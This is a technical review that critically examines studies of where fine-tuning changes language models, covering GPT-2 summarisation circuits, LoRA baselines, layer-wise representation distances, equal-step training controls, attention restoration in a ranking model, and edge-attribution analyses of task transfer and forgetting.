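To test the circuit, Mishra froze GPT-2 and added rank-8 LoRA adapters to the query and value matrices in layers 2, 3 and 5. The query matrix helps determine where a head attends, and the value matrix helps determine what it copies. The adapted model scored 0.045 higher than the base model on ROUGE-1, which is 92% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Standard LoRA gained 0.011. Mishra presents these results as validation of the circuit.

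The result depends on standard LoRA being a fair baseline, and it probably wasn't. After training, its ROUGE-2 score was 0.050, lower than the base model's 0.057. The parameter counts suggest that it had the same kind of adapters as the targeted model, but in all twelve layers instead of three. If so, it could have learned exactly what the targeted model learned by leaving the other nine layers' adapters at zero, so its poor score suggests a problem with the training.

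The training settings differed in ways that favoured the targeted model. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, was 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁵ in the paper's general configuration. It also processed 16 articles per update instead of 32. Mishra reports that it converged in six epochs (passes through the training data), compared with ten for standard LoRA, and describes this as a 40% reduction in computation. The targeted model did process 40% fewer articles, but it had 20% more updates (about 107,700, compared with about 89,700), each at a higher learning rate.

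Even these totals are uncertain. A figure tracking the targeted training covers steps 1,000 to 13,800, which is less than one epoch of the full dataset at that batch size. If the whole run was 13,800 steps and lasted six epochs, the training set had only 36,800 articles, about an eighth of the stated number.

The parameter counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives 31,000, but six rank-8 adapters with 12,288 parameters each have 73,728. No whole-number rank produces the paper's figure, since rank 3 gives 27,648 and rank 4 gives 36,864. GPT-2's code stores the query, key and value weights as a single matrix, but adapting the whole matrix at rank 8 also gives 73,728. The claimed 75% saving relative to standard LoRA is consistent with adapting three of the twelve layers.

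Mishra didn't train any of the 219 other sets of three layers, so the result can't show that layers 2, 3 and 5 are special. The paper also calls the improvement over standard LoRA significant but reports no repeated runs or error bars.

Mishra acknowledges that limited computing resources ruled out causal tracing, that larger models may work differently, and that the findings may not apply to scientific papers or legal documents. Mishra also describes the targeted training as only an "indirect validation". The paper mentions LLaMA models for cross-model validation, but it gives no results for them and later lists them as future work.

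### Interventions on summarisers

No one appears to have replicated Mishra's study or published a causal test of which heads a GPT-style model uses to write summaries. Such a test is harder to design than one for the indirect-object task. Patching works best when a prompt has one correct next word and editing the prompt changes which word that is, but an article has many acceptable summaries.

*Translation Heads* (2026) divides translation into two parts, identifying the target language and writing a sentence equivalent to the source. For each part, it uses contrasting prompts and activation patching to find the attention heads that matter. A study of summarisation could similarly separate choosing the content from wording it.

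*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to measure which content models choose to include in a summary. In its experiments, 13 models wrote summaries of controlled lengths, and the study tracked which questions about the original text could still be answered from each summary. The models were largely consistent in what they kept, but their priorities correlated only weakly with people's. The study examined only the outputs, so it can't link those priorities to particular heads.

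Researchers intervened on attention heads in older summarisers, which were encoder-decoder models. In these models, one stack of layers (the encoder) processes the article and another (the decoder) writes the summary. GPT-2 lacks the cross-attention heads that carry information from the encoder to the decoder.

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, compared two summarisers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both scored about 0.388 on ROUGE-1, but their heads had developed different roles. For example, the second model had two heads that favoured verbs, while the first had none among its most specialised heads. A single training run therefore cannot show that a task needs a head with a particular role. Fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 all start from the same pre-trained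 weights, so their heads may vary less, but Mishra did not report a second run.

In a follow-up, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), Baan and colleagues ablated the heads of the first model one at a time. This model had a head that attended to place names, which the second model lacked. Removing that head did not significantly change ROUGE-1. The only head whose removal did was one that the designers had trained to copy words from the article.

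They then trained the model to switch off heads it could do without. It switched off 34 of its 64 encoder and cross-attention heads, including the one for place names, and its ROUGE-1 score fell only from 0.388 to 0.387. Ablating single heads did more damage in this smaller model. Six heads now each caused a significant drop when ablated, and most of them attended strongly to neighbouring words. Redundancy had evidently hidden the importance of some heads, but the place-name head was dispensable even though it had the most obvious connection to news summaries. The head that Mishra found attending to paragraph openings may be dispensable too.

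Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, intervened on BART, a pre-trained encoder-decoder model fine-tuned on the same news dataset. They restricted one cross-attention head at a time to words in the article that matched the reference summary, and compared the result with making the head attend equally to everything. The restriction raised ROUGE-1 most in the top layers. It had a similar effect on two other news datasets, New York Times articles and XSum. In practice the reference summary isn't available, so they trained a separate model to predict the important words. Using its predictions to guide selected heads raised BART's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail from 0.442 to 0.455.

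This is causal evidence that attention in the top layers can influence what a summary includes. It doesn't establish which heads BART normally relies on, because a head could respond well to outside guidance without selecting content on its own. It also can't show whether early layers matter most in GPT-2, where the same heads process the article and write the summary.

The closest recent work on summaries concerns models that grade them. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied Themis, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Prometheus, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They inserted a single error into each summary, such as a wrong name or verb tense, and ran the grader on the original and altered versions. They then patched activations from the original run into the altered one to find where the error affected the rating. In both models, attention carried information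 about the error to the final token, mostly in the middle layers, and later MLP blocks turned it into a rating. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 hold 6% of the heads but 30% of those whose removal noticeably changed the result.

Vasava and Jiang repeated the patching on the base Llama 3 and found the same band of attention around layer 13, so fine-tuning hadn't created it. The clearest difference was in the MLP blocks below layer 15, whose effect at the final token was 0.056 in the base model and 0.010 in Themis, on a scale where 1 restores the original rating. The rating also became readable with the logit lens at layer 26 instead of layer 28. A search for the most changed components might have found the MLP blocks and missed the attention that both models rely on.

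The main pattern held on XSum, whose summaries are shorter and less likely to copy the article's wording. However, the study included only errors that changed the rating. The base model's rating changed in about 39% of pairs and Themis's changed much more often, so the two sets of examples may not be comparable. Grading a summary may also use different heads from writing one.

### Restoring the base weights in a search-ranking model

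In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (preprint, August 2026), Perlman, Nijasure and Allan ran the test that Mishra's study lacks, though for a different task. They examined RankLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned with LoRA to score a passage's relevance to a search query. They measured how each head's attention had changed, and restored the base model's attention weights in parts of the network to see how much performance fell.

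They did this for single heads, single layers and windows of consecutive layers. In one set of tests, they restored the base weights in the chosen part and left the rest fine-tuned. In the other, they kept the fine-tuned attention weights only in the chosen part. The MLP blocks kept their adapters throughout.

For layers and windows, each model ranked 100 passages, one of them relevant, for each of 50 queries. The metric, NDCG, is 1 when the relevant passage comes first and falls as that passage moves down the list. The base model scored 0.199, about what a random order would give, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.911.

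The most important changes were in the middle of the network. Keeping the fine-tuned attention in a six-layer window within layers 10 to 18 raised NDCG by more than 0.4, over half the full gain. Restoring the base weights in layers 13 to 18 reduced performance more than restoring them in any other six-layer window. A second version of RankLLaMA, trained on whole documents, gave a similar result for roughly layers 7 to 16. The gain of more than 0.4 includes whatever the adapted MLP blocks contribute, so it isn't due to attention alone.

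Perlman and colleagues tracked changes in the share of each head's attention that went to features search engines traditionally use. They left out attention to the first token, which receives a large share whatever the text. After fine-tuning, attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19, and attention from the passage to the query rose in layers 8 to 22.

They then compared these changes with the benefit of keeping each six-layer window. The rank correlation was 0.92 for rare words and 0.71 for attention to the query, but only 0.37 for attention between identical words. So in this model, some kinds of change were a good guide to where fine-tuning had helped. This is compatible with the weak relationship Li and colleagues reported, because their patching scores don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

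The high correlations call for some caution. A 32-layer model has 27 six-layer windows, and neighbouring windows share five of their six layers, so the comparison has far fewer than 27 independent observations. With windows of three or four layers, the correlation for rare words was still about 0.8. Perlman and colleagues also note that they haven't shown the new attention patterns cause the improvement. Restoring a layer's base weights undoes every change to its attention at once, including changes to what the heads copy.

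## Why the last layers usually change most

In most fine-tuned models, the representations near the output differ most from the base model's. Merchant and colleagues saw this in BERT, and Li and colleagues found the same with CKA in every model they tested, whether the task was sentiment, question answering or translation. Because the pattern appears for every task, it can't be used to identify which layers serve a particular one.

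In an April 2026 preprint, Billa measured how general the pattern is and tested one possible cause. The preprint covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

### The rise towards the output

Billa measured the distance between each fine-tuned model and its base model at seven depths, from a tenth of the way through the network to the last layer, and fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means the change increases towards the output. The main comparison covers nine small models, including two that aren't transformers, and five ordinary training methods, in 190 runs.

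All the training text came from Wikipedia. The decoders' objectives were next-token prediction, filling in missing spans, and two methods for training sentence vectors, SimCSE and Barlow Twins. SimCSE, for example, makes two vectors for the same sentence more alike and vectors for different sentences less alike. None of these objectives is a task like summarisation, and the decoders had already learned next-token prediction in pre-training.

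The slope of the Procrustes distance was positive in 189 of the 190 runs. The exception, a Barlow Twins run on the code model CodeGen, had a slope of −0.03. The slope was also positive in all 12 ordinary runs on larger models, though these runs used only next-token prediction and SimCSE.

Two of the five training methods favour the upper layers by design. One, which the paper calls standard, lowers the learning rate by 5% with each layer from top to bottom, so the lowest layer of a 12-layer model learns at about 57% of the top layer's rate. The other freezes the bottom half of the layers. The remaining three methods use a uniform learning rate, LoRA adapters in every layer, or frozen normalisation parameters. They still produced positive slopes in 113 of 114 runs, so training methods that favour the upper layers don't explain the pattern.

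In BERT-base, the last layer changed by a similar amount with each training method. Its Procrustes distance after training to predict masked words was 0.330 with the standard method, 0.308 with LoRA and 0.323 with the bottom half frozen. The frozen layers' outputs changed too, presumably because the word embeddings below them were still trainable.

A positive slope doesn't guarantee that the last layer changed most. The last layer did change most in 174 of the 190 runs, according to the paper's full tables, and 13 of the 16 exceptions were in CodeGen and Pythia-160m. In Pythia trained with SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 at the lowest depth, around 1.17 through the middle and only 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was still positive, at 0.418, because the lowest layers had changed so little.

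Billa repeated the standard runs with three random seeds for BERT-base and Pythia, and every slope was positive. Pythia's next-token slope barely varied (0.133, standard deviation 0.007), but its SimCSE slope varied much more (0.424, standard deviation 0.136).

### Larger updates near the loss

Layers near the output may change most only because they receive larger updates. Training measures the model's error with a loss at the output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. The error signal can weaken as it moves back. If it does, the earlier layers will change less, even when changing them would help with the task.

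Merchant and colleagues suggested this explanation in 2020, but their results also gave reason to doubt that it was complete. BERT's representations began to diverge from the base model's at layer 4 or 5 when it was fine-tuned on grammatical parsing, but only after layer 7 when it was fine-tuned to find answers in a passage. Weakening gradients alone wouldn't obviously produce that difference. However, they trained the parsing model for 20 epochs, far more than is usual for BERT, which could also have spread the change to earlier layers.

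In larger models, changes to both representations and weights also increase toward the last layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied instruction training in Mistral-7B and in OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA with the base model stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. They suggested that weakening gradients might be the cause but didn't test this.

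### The equal-step control

Billa tested the explanation by forcing every layer to take updates of the same relative size. The procedure, called equal-step, repeats three operations throughout training:

1. Save the weights and let the optimiser update them as usual.
2. For each layer, divide the size of the update by the size of the saved weights.
3. Rescale the update so that this ratio is 0.001, without altering its direction.

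Suppose a low layer and a high layer both have weights of size 50, and the optimiser's updates to them have sizes 0.01 and 0.10. The target size is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, so the procedure multiplies the low layer's update by five and halves the high layer's. If larger updates were the only reason layers nearer the output change more, that pattern should now disappear.

Billa applied the control to five small transformers with four objectives each, and later to two larger models with next-token prediction only. These are the Procrustes slopes for next-token prediction:

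| Model | Block type | Standard training | Equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In GPT-2 medium, the slope became steeper, so larger updates near the output can't be what produced it. In Pythia-160m it vanished.

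The block types differ in how attention and the MLP are connected. Leaving out normalisation, and writing x for the residual stream entering a layer, the two designs are:

- Sequential: y = x + attention(x), then output = y + MLP(y)
- Parallel: output = x + attention(x) + MLP(x)

In a sequential block, the MLP can use what the attention heads have just added to the residual stream. In a parallel block, the MLP receives the same input as the heads, so only later layers can use the heads' output.

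Across all objectives, the slope was positive in 10 of 12 cases for sequential models (BERT-base, OPT and GPT-2) and in 2 of 8 for parallel models. The count of 2 treats a slope of 0.018 in Pythia as zero, although the paper counts it as positive when grouping the runs by objective.

The training objective also mattered. With SimCSE, the slope fell to zero or below in all four decoders (from 0.849 to −0.006 in GPT-2), but rose in BERT-base from 0.546 to 0.668.

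Billa reports that the Procrustes and CKA slopes have the same sign in every run of the main study, but slopes recalculated from the published tables have opposite signs in four runs, three of which used equal-step. The difference between block types doesn't depend on these four runs. With CKA, the slope is positive in 11 of 12 runs with sequential blocks and 3 of 8 with parallel blocks.

### Reading the split

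Something other than block type may cause the split, since the five models also differ in training data, tokenizer and size, and only two of them have parallel blocks. Billa acknowledges that a causal claim would require models that differ only in block type.

The results for larger models are another reason for caution. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, both types have a positive slope for next-token prediction. The gap between their slopes narrows from 0.296 to 0.166 and reverses, so the parallel model has the steeper slope. One run of one model of each type can't establish a trend, but these results show that the difference between the two types in small models isn't a fixed property of their designs.

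In Pythia-160m, the equal-step distances were 0.37 at the lowest depth, 0.96 at the third and 0.48 at the last layer. A straight line can't capture this rise and fall, so a slope of zero doesn't mean that every layer changed equally. Equal-step training also affected how much the model changed, as well as where. The average distance across the seven depths was 0.71, compared with 0.14 under standard training, even though Billa had chosen the ratio of 0.001 to keep the total change similar.

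The control can also amplify noise. Billa attributes the SimCSE results to the lower layers of decoders receiving almost no gradient from such objectives. Scaling their tiny, mostly random updates up to the required size moves those layers a long way for no useful reason. If the slope disappears under the control, that is therefore weaker evidence for the update-size explanation than it seems.

A slope that remains is ambiguous too. Even if every layer changed by the same amount, the distance from the base model could grow with depth as the changes accumulated. This might explain a gradual rise like BERT-base's, from 0.29 to 0.51 in masked-word training with equal-step. It doesn't explain GPT-2 medium well, where the distance was 0.31 at 90% depth and 1.07 at the last layer.

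### How much of the change is in the last layer

According to Billa, the last layer accounts for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2 medium (the paper's table gives 41% and 98%). The share is 100% for OPT-125m, 47% for Pythia-160m and 56% for CodeGen. Architecture affected these shares more than the objective did.

Each percentage is the last layer's value of 1 − CKA divided by the sum of the values at all seven depths, so it doesn't measure the share of the weight changes that took place in that layer. It also depends heavily on the measure used. For next-token training in GPT-2 medium, the last layer's share is 99% with CKA but 62% with Procrustes distance.

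Unusually large activations may explain part of the gap. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found very large activations in GPT-2 models, and found that one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there. CKA depends mostly on such directions, so it will show almost no change if fine-tuning doesn't alter them, even if the rest of the representation has shifted. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found a similar problem with cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. One to five dimensions drove most of the variation in similarity but had little influence on the models' behaviour.

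Averaging over tokens can make this worse. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged the vectors of every token in decoder models. Even unrelated words looked almost identical, because one early token's huge activation dominated the average. Leaving out the first token fixed the problem. Billa averaged over all tokens except padding, so GPT-2's earlier layers probably changed more than the 99% figure suggests.

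### Comparing a peak with a reference profile

Researchers need a reference profile from training without the task before they can attribute a peak to the task. For a GPT-2 summariser, training on the same articles without summaries would provide one, as long as the objective, optimiser and number of updates were the same.

Billa's next-token runs roughly show how to use such a reference. In GPT-2 medium, standard training on Wikipedia produced a Procrustes distance of 0.05 a quarter of the way up the network and 0.80 at the last layer. If a summariser trained in the same way also had a distance of 0.80 at the last layer, we would have no reason to attribute that peak to summarisation. A distance of 0.30 a quarter of the way up would be much more interesting, but would still need a causal test.

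The reference has to match the objective because the slope depends on the objective. Billa found that in eight of nine models, objectives whose initial gradients differed more from those of the pre-training objective tended to have steeper slopes. Each of these correlations is based on only four or five objectives. BERT-base's steepest slope, 1.09 on average, came from predicting whether one sentence follows another. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "yes" for 88% of the pairs, though only half were consecutive. Billa attributes the steep slope to correcting this bias, which is different from building a new mechanism for the task.

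Training settings can also create an early peak. In Pythia-160m, next-token training with the normal settings gave a distance of 0.12 a quarter of the way up the network. With the normalisation parameters frozen and a uniform learning rate, the distance there was 0.64, the highest in the network. With the uniform rate alone, it was 0.17. All three runs used the same text and objective, so a researcher who saw only the 0.64 could easily conclude that the layer serves the task, when the settings had caused the peak.

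In one comparison of robot-control models, the form of the output changed the late layers more than the choice of tasks did. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of a model that turns images and instructions into movements, one trained to output discrete action tokens and the other continuous values. They differed most in the last third of the network. Four models that all output continuous values, each trained on a different set of tasks, were nearly identical in the middle layers and had similarities of 0.973 to 0.992 at the last layer. Without this second comparison, the difference in the late layers could have been mistaken for a sign that they had learned the robot's tasks.

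Mishra found the most change in the early layers of GPT-2 small, which the late-layer pattern can't explain. But Mishra compared attention patterns, while Billa profiled whole representations, so Billa's results can't show which layers' attention would have changed after training on unrelated text.

Large changes may also be less useful than smaller ones in other layers. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Weights changed more in layers closer to the output, but the changes that correlated best with gains in accuracy were in layers about 60% of the way from input to output.

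Zhao and colleagues tested more directly how useful different layers are by restricting LoRA adapters to parts of the network. In the smallest OLMo2 model, adapting only the top fifth of the layers gave 13.5% accuracy on school mathematics problems, against 19% for all layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adapting a single inner fifth gave 37.5%, against 28% for all layers. These results show where training can be effective, but not which layers an ordinary fine-tuned model relies on.

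## Sentiment, question answering and translation: do the layers that change most matter most?

Li and colleagues directly tested whether fine-tuned models rely most on the layers that change most, and reported a weak relationship between how much a layer changed and how much it mattered.

### Four models and six datasets

Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B separately on each of six datasets, two per task, which gave 24 fine-tuned models.

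| Task | Dataset | Text | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Yelp | Customer reviews | 9,900 | Accuracy |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | 15,000 | Accuracy |
| Question answering | SQuAD | Wikipedia passages | 9,900 | F1 |
| Question answering | CoQA | Conversations about a passage | 36,000 | F1 |
| English to French | KDE4 | Software text | 27,000 | BERTScore |
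| English to French | Tatoeba | Volunteers' example sentences | 36,000 | BERTScore |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. BERTScore compares the vectors of a translation's words with those of the reference translation.

For each layer, Li and colleagues averaged the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' attention, and used the logit lens to grade the answer readable at that layer. They then ran EAP on the fine-tuned models only. For sentiment, the metric was the score of the right label minus that of the highest-scoring wrong label. For the other tasks, they took the same difference at each token of the reference answer, given the earlier reference tokens, and summed the differences. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and summed the scores in each layer to get its importance.

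### Three measures of change

Attention changed in different layers depending on the model and the task. The logit lens results were more consistent, with early layers producing poor answers in both the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions and the fine-tuned version doing better mostly in the later layers. CKA was the most consistent, with the largest changes between about 90% depth and the last layer in every model and on every dataset. Which layers changed most can therefore depend on the measure, even within the same model.

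The CKA peak is in the late layers, where it usually is, so it reveals little about the tasks. The logit lens is also biased towards late layers, because earlier ones hold information in forms that the output matrix can't read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* describes a related problem in image models fine-tuned to count objects, where information can be readable from a layer without influencing the answer, or influence the answer without being readable.

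A different problem with the attention scores is that they are extraordinarily high in Llama-3.2-1B. Its average divergences were about 7 to 10 nats, compared with 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models have more reusable features and so need to change less. But an attention row reaches 7 nats if the base model puts all its attention on one token and the fine-tuned model puts less than 0.1% on it, and the most changed head in Mishra's GPT-2 scored only 0.85.

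The training settings don't explain such a large shift. Both Llama models used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and went through the SQuAD examples twice. Because of its larger batches, Llama-3.2-1B received only about 620 updates, a quarter as many as Llama-2-7B. The CKA results are also hard to reconcile with a large change in attention throughout the network, since they place the main change in the last tenth. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared activations in Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size, before and after training on four separate tasks and found that, by a simple measure, they had barely changed.

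A numerical artefact could produce values like these. Suppose the base model gives a token a weight of 0.3, the fine-tuned model's weight rounds to zero, and the program replaces the zero with 10⁻¹² to avoid an infinite logarithm. That token alone adds 7.9 nats. This is only a guess, but the figures for Llama-3.2-1B need checking before anyone uses them as evidence that small models change more.

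### Where the important edges are

To express how concentrated the importance was, Li and colleagues divided each layer's total by the sum over all L layers, which gives a share p for each, and calculated a normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = −Σ p(i) × log p(i) / log L

The result is 0 if one layer has all the importance and 1 if every layer has the same amount. Importance scored 0.40 to 0.74 across the models and tasks, always lower than the score for the change in attention. Li and colleagues conclude that the important components are highly localised.

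The lower end of that range does indicate a few layers, since an entropy of 0.40 in a 12-layer model is equivalent to importance spread evenly over 2.7 layers. The upper end, 0.74, is equivalent to 6.3 layers, or about half the network. The method also lowers the entropy, because a layer with no edges in the top 400 gets an importance of exactly zero, even though attention changes somewhat in every layer.

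Importance looks less localised when measured by heads rather than edges. In GPT-2 Small, the top 400 edges are about 1.2% of the total, but they involve between 80 and 109 of the 144 heads, depending on the dataset. They also involve the final output more often than expected from its share of the components.

Li and colleagues also checked how many of these heads were induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps a model continue repeated text. In three of the four models, the overlap was highest for question answering, which they suggest may be because the answers have to come from the passage. In GPT-2 Small, though, even the highest overlap is about what chance would give. The circuit for CoQA, a question-answering dataset, has 109 heads and the model has 24 induction heads, so random sets of those sizes would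 share about 18. The published overlap works out to 19. For SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the overlap is 2, where chance would give 13. Induction heads therefore seem to be underrepresented in GPT-2's sentiment circuits, but there is no sign that they are overrepresented in its question-answering circuit.

### Do the top edges matter?

Patching showed that the top 400 edges matter more than random ones, but a second test on the same edges is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues kept only these edges, set every other edge's contribution to zero, and found that the models retained at least 90% of their performance.

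That doesn't fit easily with the damage from random edges. In GPT-2 Small, a random set of 400 edges would include about five of the top 400. Corrupting such a set reduced performance by 55% to 67%, while removing all of the roughly 32,000 edges outside the top 400 reduced it by no more than 10%. This may be partly because corrupted values give later layers false information, whereas zeros only remove information. If so, the patching results depend heavily on the values the corrupted prompt introduces.

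The corruption was crude because models like these don't learn a mask token in pre-training, so the marker itself is an odd input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common interventions often push a network's internal values outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Li and colleagues tried other replacement words only for sentiment in GPT-2 Small, where the corruption changes at most three words. Such a test is more important for translation, where the whole source sentence is masked.

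### How weak is the relation?

Li and colleagues write that the size of the internal change is "only weakly correlated" with causal relevance, but they give no correlation coefficient. Their evidence is the entropies and a set of charts in which the layers with the most changed attention often don't have the highest importance.

The entropies measure how concentrated change and importance each are across layers, so they can't show whether the layers that change most matter most. For example, if a four-layer model's change is split (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and its importance (1, 0, 0, 0), the entropies are far apart, but both quantities peak in the first layer.

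The comparison is also mismatched, because the change in attention covers only heads, while a layer's importance includes its MLP block. A layer could rank first in importance because of an MLP block that fine-tuning had altered considerably, and the attention score would not reflect that change. Li and colleagues compared whole layers, though they could have compared individual heads, since they had a change score for every head and EAP scores for the edges attached to it.

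A weak correlation may also arise because the layers changed by similar amounts, leaving little variation for importance to correlate with. If the range of 7 to 10 nats covers all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, attention changed by nearly the same amount in each layer, with a normalised entropy above 0.99.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report correlation coefficients for individual attention heads. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. For each version, they learned a mask that gives each head a value between 0 and 1 to pick out the heads carrying the answer. They compared the change in a head's mask value with its necessity, which is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when they disrupt the head. The correlation was −0.125 after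 supervised fine-tuning (p = 0.12) and 0.022 after reinforcement learning.

Both values are close to zero, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion. But the change in the mask can be positive or negative, so if fine-tuning had strengthened half of the important heads and weakened the other half, the correlation would still be near zero even though those heads had changed most. Correlating necessity with the absolute change would avoid this problem. The mask also records whether a head belongs to the circuit, so a head could change a lot internally and keep the same mask value.

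Neither study tests whether the changes themselves improved performance. Zhao and colleagues came closer by swapping blocks of layers between the base and instruction-trained versions of a model. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, on a broad test of knowledge, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to rank the layers. Swapping layers can locate an improvement only if the two versions differ clearly on the test, as the base and fine-tuned versions of RankLLaMA did.

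Training blocks of layers separately produces much larger differences. In *DiaBlo* (2025), fine-tuning only the first eight layers of Llama 3 8B gave 60.7% on school mathematics problems, compared with 31.6% for only the last eight. The last layers were the least useful to train, but like Zhao and colleagues' LoRA results, this only shows where a model can learn.

### Training on one task and testing on another

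Li and colleagues next asked whether shared components help a model transfer what it learns. They fine-tuned on one task, tested on another and compared the change in score with the overlap between the two tasks' top 400 edges. Their six datasets give 24 ordered pairs whose tasks differ, such as Yelp then SQuAD. Training on the first task usually lowered the score on the second. According to the paper, the drop was larger for pairs with more overlap in all four models, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 Small.

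The published figures only partly support this. The table below gives rank correlations recalculated from the paper's 24 pairs, along with the average loss by training task. The paper lists the changes without signs, and the calculation treats them all as losses. If any were gains, the results would change.

| Model | Edges in common | Rank correlation of overlap and loss | Mean loss after sentiment | Mean loss after question answering | Mean loss after translation |
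|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 31–43% | 0.0 | 44% | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 28–42% | 0.6 | 55% | 32% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20–35% | 0.4 | 81% | 7% | 15% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4–47% | −0.2 | 12% | 27% | 4% |

The reported pattern appears in two models, is absent in one and is weakly reversed in another. In Llama-2-7B, the largest loss, 88% on Tatoeba after training on SQuAD, occurs in the pair that shares the fewest edges. The 24 pairs also aren't independent, because they come from only six training runs per model.

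In Llama-3.2-1B, the training task predicts the loss far better than the overlap does. Every pair with sentiment as the training task lost at least 52%, and no other pair lost more than 30%, although the average overlap was almost the same in the two groups (29% and 28%). A model trained to reply with a single label may keep replying with labels when asked to translate, regardless of which edges the tasks share.

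*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) distinguishes three possible causes of forgotten facts. The model may learn a way of answering and apply it everywhere, new facts may compete with old ones for limited capacity, or new facts may interfere with similar old ones. The paper attributes the forgetting to interference between similar facts. Li and colleagues explain their losses in a related way, as components adapted to one task that no longer suit another. The results for Llama-3.2-1B look more like a learned way of answering applied everywhere.

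The correlation also leaves out pairs of similar tasks, which the paper lists separately. When both datasets were for the same task, training on one improved the other in 23 of 24 cases across the four models. In GPT-2 Small, SST-2 shares 37.25% of its top edges with Yelp and 36.75% with CoQA. Training on SST-2 raised the Yelp score by 29% and changed the CoQA score by 48%, apparently for the worse. So we can't predict from overlap alone whether training on one task will help or harm another.

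Edge overlap also doesn't reliably indicate which tasks are alike. In Llama-2-7B, the two sentiment datasets shared 8% to 17% of their edges, while Yelp and SQuAD shared about 45%. Rai and colleagues found average Jaccard overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between versions of a single task. By the same measure, the overlap between the dissimilar tasks in GPT-2 Small is 0.18 to 0.27. Overlap in whole components would have been even less informative. In Li and Subramani's Gemma-2 models, the EAP-IG circuits for any two tasks had a component overlap of at least 0.62, and those for Boolean logic and the indirect-object task were identical.

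Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing. They used gradients to find the 10% of MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B most relevant to each of 12 tasks. Switching off a task's neurons lowered the average score on generation tasks from 45.6 to 32.0, compared with 42.3 for the same number of random neurons. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the score fell from 34.7 to 25.5, compared with 31.3 for random neurons. As they trained a larger share of the neurons relevant to three tasks, the overlap with other tasks' neurons grew, and performance on those other tasks usually improved.

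Raising the share also trains more of the network, which could improve results regardless of the overlap. Leng and Xiong ran a further experiment to rule this out and report that their conclusion held. The one clear exception they found was that training on classification did not help with generation tasks, although training on generation did help with classification. The two studies are easier to reconcile if the kind of output a model has learned to produce matters most. Leng and Xiong's gains came mainly from transfer between tasks of the same kind or from generation to classification, while Li and colleagues' correlation covers only tasks that differ.

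### Freezing the shared components

Li and colleagues tested whether the shared components cause the loss, since a correlation between overlap and loss doesn't show that they do. They identified the components that two tasks had in common, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. They report that the score on the second task was between 2% and 84% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations of training and test task, in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B.

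These percentages are relative to the score after ordinary fine-tuning, which makes some of them look better than they are. Llama-3.2-1B lost between 83% and 99% of its translation score after sentiment training, so at most 17% remained. Freezing the shared components raised that remainder by 7.9%, to at most about 18% of the original score. At the other extreme, Qwen2-0.5B lost between 31% and 42% of its translation score after training on question answering, and freezing raised what was left by 84%. That would put its score above the base model's, so recovering lost performance can't be the whole explanation.

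Li and colleagues don't report a control in which they froze an equal number of randomly chosen components, or how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. Both omissions matter because freezing any large part of a network leaves less of it free to change, and a model that learns less of the new task may forget less of the old one, whichever components are frozen.

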